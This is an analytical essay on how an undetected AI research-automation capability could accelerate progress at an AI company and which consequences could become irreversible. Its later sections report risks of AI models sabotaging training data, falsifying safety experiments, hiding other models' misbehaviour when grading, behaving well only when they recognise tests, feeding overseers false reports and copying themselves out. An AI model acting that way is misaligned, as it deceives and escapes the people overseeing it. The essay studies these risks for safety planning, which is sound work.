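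Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. *METR Time Horizons* gives a similar figure but expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because of how companies have scaled reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. They could multiply its budget quickly while it was small, but this gets harder once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute. METR had also replaced some of its tasks, so part of the apparent change may come from the choice of tasks.

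Anthropic's examples do not show a steady acceleration. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to show that progress slowed, but they give no sign that AI had begun to speed it up. For the later Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because the test had no harder tasks.

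The research organisation Epoch AI found a clearer change on its public index, where the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI also found a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's task lengths in October 2024. It used the logarithm of task length for this test, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and an acceleration as a bend.

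The date of the speedup matters more than its size, because in April 2024 the best models could handle only a few minutes of programming and so cannot have done much AI research. Epoch AI points instead to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to the growing use of reinforcement learning. The pace of progress can therefore nearly double without AI research automation, and a company whose pace doubles still has to find out why. METR's guess of 80% is the only published estimate for 2026 based on inside access.

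METR's baseline also begins in March 2024, about when this earlier acceleration started, so the doubling at Anthropic is relative to a pace that was already fast. If the whole industry sped up by a factor of 1.9 in 2024 and by METR's more cautious estimate of 1.4 since October 2025, it is now moving about 2.7 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023. This figure is rough because the two versions of the index differ.

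Companies have also begun to publish pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released OpenAI's. Loss falls over time at both companies. It is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. A company could improve much faster at that stage while its loss curve looked ordinary.

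### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

The only candidate for a sudden change is Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of the apparent jump in its title. The dispute is about the jump's cause and whether it will last.

One explanation for the jump is compute. The essay speculates that Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend for leading models at that date. But this may have been a big step up from Anthropic's own earlier models, especially since leaked information described a new tier, larger than Opus. If so, much of the jump would be Anthropic catching up with the trend, and later models would return to a slower pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also considers whether the spring jump was a single data point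 from an unusually large training run.

The jump may also be smaller than it looks. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would raise their scores on its own index above what Epoch AI would find.

A single jump that fits eight months of progress into two gains six months. In a year that otherwise ran at the old pace, that would make 18 months of progress, a speed-up of 1.5 times. To reach METR's 1.9, the rest of the year's progress would have had to run at about 1.4 times the old pace. So a jump could account for about half of the acceleration, but probably not all of it.

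Later models support a mixture of this kind. Mowshowitz pointed out that the unreleased models do not fit a single step at Mythos. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. dprkay also thinks two of the unreleased models are different checkpoints of the same pretrained models as public ones. If so, they add less independent evidence than they seem to. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

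Neither explanation helps the gradualist much. If Mythos was a jump, then a single model brought six extra months of progress at once, and a company that misjudged it would have made a large error. If it was not, the underlying trend has become steeper. The gradualist can fairly reply that a jump caused by a bigger training run has nothing to do with AI automating research, and that the company knows in advance when it will use more compute. This is probably the most reassuring point in the dispute, because a developer can schedule extra tests around a large training run, though not around an improvement it doesn't know is coming.

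### The case for gradual progress

The gradualist position is compatible with continued AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of change in people and organisations will limit AI's effects more than capability does. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

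Much of the evidence from Anthropic fits this view. The gains are largest in code and in experiments with a fixed goal, and small in choosing a direction. METR found no important part of training that AI could handle alone. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. It cites Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the whole would go only twice as fast.

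On this account, AI research automation proceeds through a long series of bottlenecks. Removing one exposes the next, and each takes time to find and fix. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop took a similar view of AI tools. Programmers have been automating parts of their own jobs for 70 years, and each time people moved on to the work that remained. If a developer misjudged one model in such a process, the next would be only slightly better, and nothing terrible would have happened in between.

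Gradualists can also point out that a total can accelerate even if none of its parts does. For example, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic had become a larger part of it. The same could happen inside a company if it moved people from slow projects to fast ones.

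The argument has weakened somewhat this year. Its strictest version holds that extra labour achieves little without extra compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules that version out, though compute could still become a limit later. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled despite the bottlenecks it names, at least so far. The gap between checkable and open-ended work is also less reassuring when so much AI research consists of running an experiment and checking a score. AI is now good at scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Anthropic argues that this work produces most of the progress between big new ideas, which arrive years apart.

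### Smooth can still be fast

Even if the gradualists are right that there are no jumps, the capability could still grow substantially before a developer notices it.

The share of research that Claude leads is a convenient example, because Anthropic measured it in February and August 2026, the same months in which it published its risk reports. The share could have risen from under 1% to 26% without a jump in ability. If it started at 1% in February and followed the S-shaped formula that relates ability to test scores, with ability rising by the same amount each month, it would have been about 6% in May, 10% in mid-June and 26% in August. If Anthropic had decided to act at 10%, the share would have reached that level about two months before the next report, with nothing unusual happening that day.

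The same curve reaches 92% by February 2027, while a straight line through the two measurements reaches only 51%. An extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, which Mowshowitz quotes, is closer to the straight line, with near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Two measurements are too few to tell which curve is right, so in one more half-year between reviews, automation could spread to either another quarter or another two thirds of all the research at the company.

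Gradual change has the advantage that a developer can extrapolate it and raise the alarm early. Anthropic's threshold allows for this with the words "or expect". But such forecasts have a poor record. Extrapolating the growth in code output from the first to the second quarter of 2026 would have predicted about 11 times the old level for the third. Using the previous quarter's faster growth would have predicted about 19 times, but Anthropic reported over 45 times.

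Gradual change is also harder to notice in one way, because it doesn't give people a reason to stop and check, as the jump with Mythos did. When the pace rises slowly and the measurements are noisy, nobody can tell when it passed a given point. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and METR's November estimate was 1.9, with an interval starting at 1.5. These estimates are consistent with no change between the two dates, but also with the pace having passed twice the old rate in that time.

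So the gradualist reply supports frequent checks and low thresholds more than it supports worrying less about a miss. A developer that reviews its models every six months and wants to raise the alarm before AI leads a quarter of its research would have had to do so in February, when AI still led less than 1%.

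## How much progress could build up before the error is found?

The harm from a miss depends partly on how much research the company gets done before anyone corrects the mistake. That depends on how long the lag lasts, how fast research is moving when it begins, and whether research keeps speeding up.

The speed could keep rising because of a feedback loop. Researchers use a model to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which helps them find improvements sooner, such as a better training method or a way to run the model with less compute. The company builds these into its next model, which does more of the research, does it better, or runs in more copies on the same chips. The next round of improvements then arrives sooner still, unless improvements have become harder to find. They usually do, so it is an open question whether the loop speeds up or slows down.

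### Months of progress inside a lag

Suppose a company clears a model that has actually raised its research speed to 1.5 times what it would be without AI help. If the speed stays there, each month before the error is found produces as much progress as a month and a half without AI help.

If the speed instead doubles every six months, it is 1.5 × 2^(t/6) after t months. The progress over a lag of T months is the area under that curve:

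∫₀ᵀ 1.5 × 2^(t/6) dt = 1.5 × (6 / ln 2) × (2^(T/6) − 1) ≈ 13 × (2^(T/6) − 1).

| Lag | Normal months of progress at a steady 1.5 | Normal months of progress if the speed doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 6 months | 9 | 13 |
| 12 months | 18 | 39 |

The company would have made some of this progress without AI, so the extra progress is each figure minus the lag. That is 1.5, 3 and 6 months at a steady speed, and 2.4, 7 and 27 months with compounding. Increasing the lag from six to twelve months therefore doubles the extra progress in the steady case and nearly quadruples it in the compounding case.

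Compounding makes a lag much worse only when the lag is long. If a company finds its errors within three months, compounding adds less than one month of progress. A company that takes eleven months, as Anthropic did to notice its missing filters, would be close to the bottom row. Not all of the extra progress is harmful, since a company that had recognised the capability might have kept up the same pace with better safeguards.

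### When does the loop sustain itself?

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a company whose AI systems can do all of its research and whose stock of chips never grows. They ask whether better software alone could make progress keep accelerating.

Their answer depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because each doubling of software then takes more than twice as much work as the last, while the workforce has only doubled.

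They illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need 4.5 months for the third, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers finish in 1.5 months. The time per doubling then shrinks by a quarter each round, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop a real company long before that.

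To estimate r, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by Epoch AI that compares the growth of research effort in several fields with the improvement in their algorithms. The central estimates are 1.4 for computer vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities and better tools built around a model. Allowing for these, Eth and Davidson guess that r for AI software is now between 1 and 4.

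They have several doubts about this guess. The vision estimate uses the number of published authors to measure research effort, and it concerns the computing power needed to train systems, whereas their model depends on the computing power needed to run them. There is presumably a limit to how good software can get on any given set of chips, so r must eventually fall to zero, and nobody knows how soon. Their most serious doubt is that some of the progress the estimates credit to researchers may have come from better and more plentiful chips, since computing power was growing quickly while all of these fields improved.

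Treating twice as many AI researchers as equivalent to better ones is also a problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of automated work that each chip can do. An intelligence explosion needs a return above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the company has a huge workforce waiting for people to finish the tasks that AI cannot do. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks.

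Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 on capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other factors combined. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency progress is slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it is fastest.

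Whether r is just above or just below 1 matters less than one might expect to a company worried about a lag of a few months. In Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the pace of progress doubles after r/(r − 1) doublings of the software. That is one and a half doublings if r is 3, and three and a half if r is 1.4, by which point the software is about 11 times as good. If r is 1.07, it takes about 15 doublings, which make the software tens of thousands of times as good. Until then, the pace would look almost steady.

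A loop that fizzles can also be fast at first. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They very roughly compare this with a year's improvement in leading AI systems at the time they wrote, from software and hardware together.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

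Eth and Davidson start from full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
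- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the gain in index points from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

The second number must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

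To estimate how much each point has been worth, they spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it still falls short of the threshold. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). That estimate makes the first number about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The threshold would be higher if research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes. They may be, since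 OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. At present the model is more useful for working out which data to ask companies for than for deciding whether the loop sustains itself.

A temporary acceleration could also do all its damage before it is detected. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI is good at optimising and half from a process it cannot improve. Even if AI removed the first half, overall efficiency would only double, and then the spurt would end. But if efficiency normally triples in a year, a doubling equals seven or eight months of normal algorithmic progress. A company that missed the capability for three months could go through the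 whole spurt before noticing.

### The compute objection

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against an explosion. They say AI research needs experimental data as well as thinking, so a growing workforce of artificial researchers would soon run short of chips. To get more chips, AI would have to speed up the semiconductor industry and probably much of the economy that supplies it.

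Amdahl's law gives the simplest version of this limit. If researchers spend a share w of their time waiting for compute, and everything else goes s times as fast, the overall speed is

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

If half the time is spent waiting and half thinking, making the thinking three times as fast makes the whole process 1.5 times as fast, which is the starting point in the example above. Making the thinking ten times as fast raises the overall figure to 1.8. The overall figure cannot exceed 2, however fast the thinking becomes.

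This assumes that researchers go on running the same experiments. In practice, someone with more time to think might design a better experiment and need fewer of them. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and research labour. Economists often assume that σ is constant and use the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) formula. With equal weights on compute K and research labour L, it is

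output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose both inputs start at 1, compute stays at 1, and labour grows. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so output cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
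| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same results as Amdahl's law with half the time spent waiting. The ceiling on output rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, but with ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.8 gives only about one and a half times as much output as 0.5. The dispute over elasticity therefore matters more for where an acceleration would end than for its first few months.

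Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrow one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that with this elasticity, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also observe that, of the fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that one depends on the other. Like some of the Georgetown participants, they note that the long history of automation in programming has brought no explosion.

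The last argument was stronger in early 2025, before METR measured a rough doubling of the pace at Anthropic. Factories are also a distant comparison for AI research, and Erdil and Barnett accept that all this evidence is of low quality. Tom Davidson replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that even with a compute bottleneck, if ρ is −0.2 (an elasticity of 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

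### An attempt to measure the bottleneck

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. It uses 27 observations of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

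The first version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no ceiling. The second version used a different input, the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute per researcher grew enormously, but so did the compute that each of these experiments needed. The estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

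Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. The available data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%, which would make research compute nine times training compute. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

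The first result also depends on how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use a different method, the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89. In their theory, an explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1, though they describe the two results as qualitatively similar. For a company with a lag of a year or less, the difference between 0.89 and 1 would hardly matter, since the equal-weights formula puts the ceiling at over 300.

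Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly vary how much staff and compute its teams get, then compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

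### The example with a ceiling

A ceiling changes the earlier example less than one might expect. If the speed starts at 1.5 and doubles every six months, it reaches a ceiling of 2 after about two and a half months. The progress over the three lags is then as follows, with a ceiling of 5 for comparison.

| Lag | No ceiling | Ceiling of 5 | Ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
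| 6 months | 13 | 13 | 11.3 |
| 12 months | 39 | 38 | 23.3 |

A ceiling of 2 cuts about 16 months of progress during the longest lag and almost none during the shortest. A ceiling of 5, implied by the manufacturing figure, makes hardly any difference within a year. The speed would actually level off gradually, so a ceiling would have some effect sooner than this table shows.

The compute objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a missed capability would lead to an explosion, but a weaker reason not to worry about the detection lag. Even if compute limits the speedup to a factor of 2, a company that took a year to find its error would have made nearly two years of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace is already about twice the old one, so a limit of 2 may also be too low for Anthropic.

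The ceiling on the speedup could also rise during the lag. Amdahl's law applies to work that only people can do, just as it applies to time spent waiting for chips. If chips are plentiful and AI does its share of the work almost instantly, raising that share from 50% to 54% lifts the ceiling from 2-fold to about 2.2-fold. Raising it from 95% to 99% lifts the ceiling from 20-fold to 100-fold. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. An error of four percentage points in an evaluator's estimate of AI's share therefore matters much more near full automation than halfway there.

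### Ways around the limit

Companies could respond to a shortage of compute by running smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If it became efficient enough, any researcher with a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3.

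This works only if small experiments remain informative. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments on something like GPT-3 might reveal little about a far more advanced model. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale, so a company that experimented only on small models might overlook many of the gains. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, learning from small experiments does not remove the bottleneck if the size of a useful experiment keeps growing with the largest model. To remove it, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

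AI could also help a company get more from its experiments by finding bugs before a run starts, dropping unpromising ideas, and stopping a run as soon as the result is clear. In the Amdahl example, learning the same amount from half as much compute would halve the waiting time and raise the ceiling from 2 to 4. This seems the most plausible way around the limit over a short lag, because it needs no new chips. But it requires good judgement about which experiments are worth running, and in Anthropic's tests models rarely improved on a researcher's good choice.

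The supply of compute is growing too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But normal progress already includes rapid growth in compute, so the ceiling rises only if the supply grows faster than it used to. Revenue from better models could speed up that growth by paying for more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower. They also report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

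During a detection lag of a few months, a company can reassign chips it already has more easily than it can add new ones. It could move some from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue. It would also have to divide its research chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

Training time also limits how much progress could build up. A new method speeds up further research only once it is in a model that researchers can use, and training a new generation can take months. Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms could gradually shorten training runs. Until that happens, a three-month lag may leave time for at most one turn of the feedback loop, although improvements to the tools around a model can take effect much sooner.

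### How fast is research going to begin with?

The examples so far assumed a starting speed of 1.5. A real company has to infer its speed from things it can observe, such as how much more its researchers produce with AI, and people disagree widely about how to do this.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Its staff had reported a fourfold uplift, which suggests that around 40-fold would be needed. Redwood Research estimates about fivefold, and understands the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to imply about eightfold.

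Redwood uses the same 0.55 exponent as the formula Kwa cites, but applies it only to the search for better algorithms. It assumes that better algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect, supply the rest. For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must then go 2.5 times as fast, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. With experiment compute fixed, this requires labour to speed up by a factor of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

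The result is very sensitive to the exponent. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, which give results from about 21 down to 3.7. A result of around 40 requires an exponent of about 0.25. If Anthropic means the same thing by uplift, it must think that extra labour contributes even less than Redwood's lowest exponent implies.

Anthropic may well mean something other than uplift in Redwood's strict sense, which covers everything that technical staff do. Redwood guessed that Anthropic's true uplift in that sense was only about 1.55 when staff were reporting 4. Redwood has no objection if Anthropic meant only that its survey would show an uplift of 40 by the time progress had doubled, but it asks the company to make that clear.

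Later evidence favours a figure well below 40, since Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by the time staff were informally reporting a twelvefold uplift. This comparison is imperfect because AI was probably not the only cause of the doubling and informal reports of uplift are unreliable.

The seriousness of a lag depends heavily on how uplift is converted into overall pace. Suppose the true uplift, in Redwood's sense, is four for six months. With Redwood's exponent, the overall pace is about 1.75 times normal and the lag adds four and a half months of extra progress. With an exponent of 0.25, the pace is about 1.28 times normal and the lag adds less than two months. A company that wrongly used the lower exponent would underestimate the extra progress by more than half, even if it had measured its researchers' productivity perfectly.

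## Which consequences could not be reversed in time?

Extra months of progress do lasting damage only if something irreversible happens during them. A company can cut off its researchers' access to a model within hours, but it cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. Most possible results of a miss are harder to reverse than the first case and easier than the second. The times below are rough guesses because several of these results have never occurred.

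| Result of a miss | What has to happen first | How to undo it | When it becomes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers have the model, or a setting is too loose | Only the wrong verdict | Withdraw access or change the setting, within hours | Hardly ever, while the company controls its computers |
| Unchecked code and training data | The model's work enters shared systems | Find it and redo it, over weeks or months | Gradually, as more work depends on it |
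| Lost human expertise | Staff stop doing the work, or leave | Retrain or hire, over months or years | Gradually, over years |
| A misaligned successor | A model with unintended goals does much of the work on the next one, and tests fail to reveal it | Go back to the last trustworthy model | After one or more generations, so probably months |
| Concentrated power | One company or state gains a large lead and uses it | Laws, elections or competition, if they still work | Unknown, perhaps years |
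| Knowledge of new methods | A rival learns the method | No known way | At once |
| Stolen or published weights | Someone copies the files out | No known way once copies spread | Within hours or days |

These consequences are listed by how hard they are to reverse, not by how serious they are. If a rival learns a method it would have discovered itself a month later, the leak is permanent but does little harm. A misaligned successor might be reversible for months and still be the most serious consequence on the list.

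### Work that others have built on

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports what 20 experts broadly agreed on at a two-day workshop. One concern is that automated research could corrupt the code, data and experiments behind a company's future models in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert". A model with unintended goals could slip dangerous material into the training data it writes, or falsify the results of a safety experiment. If the company uses it to grade other models, it could leave their bad behaviour out of its reports. A model without such goals could do some of the same damage by mistake.

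A change is hard to reverse when later work depends on it. Deleting a bad data file takes a minute, but a company that has already trained a model on the file may have to retrain the model and repeat any experiments that used it.

The company also has to find the bad file among a great deal of other material. Anthropic's second-quarter pace was eight times the 2024 level, so three months of code at that pace equals two years of output at the old rate. At the third-quarter pace, three months of code equals more than 11 years. Nobody is going to reread all of it, even though reading code is quicker than writing it and much of this code may be unimportant.

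Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, makes a similar estimate for a fully automated laboratory. Ten thousand AI researchers, each producing a thousand tokens (word fragments) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people working full time could read about a hundred million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that. Most of the output would be routine, but people would depend on AI systems to identify the parts that were not.

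AI reviewers can help. Anthropic found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public chat site. Those bugs were accidents, though. To look for deliberate sabotage, a company would need a reviewer it trusted more than the model being checked.

Human expertise fades more slowly. One Anthropic employee said this spring that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose to print these two remarks, so they don't show how common the problem is. A good programmer could probably relearn to write code fairly quickly, but it would be harder to work out how systems function when AI built them and no person ever understood them.

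### Successors, power and things nobody can recall

The missed model could produce a misaligned successor only if it had goals that nobody intended, did enough of the work on the next model to pass them on, and got past the company's tests. Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also thinks models might become aligned and capable enough to solve the problem themselves, and says it is least certain about this part of the future.

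Tests may not break the chain, because a model that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests. Lermen cites work on Mythos Preview in which Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that the model recognised a test in about 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned the test in only about 1%. Lermen also argues that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, because benchmark scores are easy to check and there is no comparable score for honesty.

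A company can go back to an earlier model as long as it still has one it trusts. If it builds a new generation every four months and finds an error after a year, it has to go back three generations and give up most of a year's work. Lermen uses the term "unrecoverable alignment failure" for the point at which the company can no longer revert, retrain or pause. In his illustrative scenario, a system first feeds false reports to the people watching it and then obtains computing power elsewhere. Until that second step, the company could still stop it by shutting down its own data centre.

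It is harder to say when a concentration of power becomes irreversible. Governments have broken up powerful companies before, so the kind of lead that Stix and colleagues feared is not permanent in itself. It becomes permanent if its holder can also block the laws or competitors that would end it.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Clymer and colleagues worry about thieves who use a stolen model to build stronger ones without hiring researchers, and about models that copy themselves off the company's computers and become dangerous only after months or years of further improvement. Missing a capability makes both more likely, because a company has less reason to guard a model heavily if it thinks the model is weak. The company could not fix its security quickly, since Clymer and colleagues expect defences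 against the best-funded attackers to take years of work. They also accept that spreading capabilities can strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power, so not everyone would count every leak as a loss.

Once rivals learn a method that a model discovered, deleting the model does not undo the leak. Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence because of this risk. How much a leaked method matters depends on how soon others would have found it. If the leading American companies really are only a few months apart, a leak mostly gives rivals the method a few months early, but the company may have meant to use those months to fix its mistake.

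### Can the company simply stop the model?

A sceptic could reply that most of this is recoverable. The model runs on computers that the company owns or rents, so the company can stop it, restore an earlier version and search the logs. Clymer and colleagues themselves think growing automation is unlikely to catch developers off guard, because developers can track how much of the work agents do.

The best outside evidence partly supports this reply. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without METR disclosing it, and the models covered are now at least eight months old.

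The reply shows that a company can stop a model, but the company must also be willing to. Clymer and colleagues define their first danger point as the stage at which giving up AI agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. At that stage, a company could still withdraw access within hours, but few managers would do it on suspicion alone.

Competition makes pausing even harder. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. Nolan also doubted that the leading companies would agree to a joint pause when three of them had stock market listings coming up.

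Controlling the computers also doesn't help with stolen weights or with methods that rivals already know. So the reply holds for the top half of the table and for the early stages of a misaligned successor, provided the company finds the error and is willing to pay to correct it.

### The decision window

For each result there is a last moment at which a response still works. Let T be the time from the capability's appearance to that moment, L the detection lag, and R the time the response takes. The decision window is T − L, and the response comes in time only if

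L + R ≤ T.

In the first section's example, the window was 18 months at the old pace, long enough for a law that takes a year. If the unrecognised model doubles the pace, the window is only six months. The company still has time to review its models and change its conduct, but the law comes six months too late. A faster pace can therefore rule out some kinds of response altogether.

Institutions differ enormously in how long they take.

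| Response | Example | Time taken | Progress in that time at twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of one company | METR's second review of Anthropic, from first day to publication | About 3 months | 6 months |
| State law | California's Senate Bill 53, from bill to force | About 1 year | 2 years |
| Law across many countries | The EU's AI Act, from proposal in 2021 to force in 2024 | Over 3 years | Over 6 years |
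| Arms control treaty | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, from first talks in 1981 to force in 1988 | Over 6 years | About 13 years |

These times understate how slow the institutions are, because a law usually phases in its duties and a treaty needs inspectors. Anthropic says that the infrastructure and trust behind regimes like the one around the nuclear treaty took decades to build. Amodei makes the same complaint about politics in general in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

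Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects new models that significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment to arrive "every couple of weeks" at the current pace. Even a three-month review would overlap with several of them.

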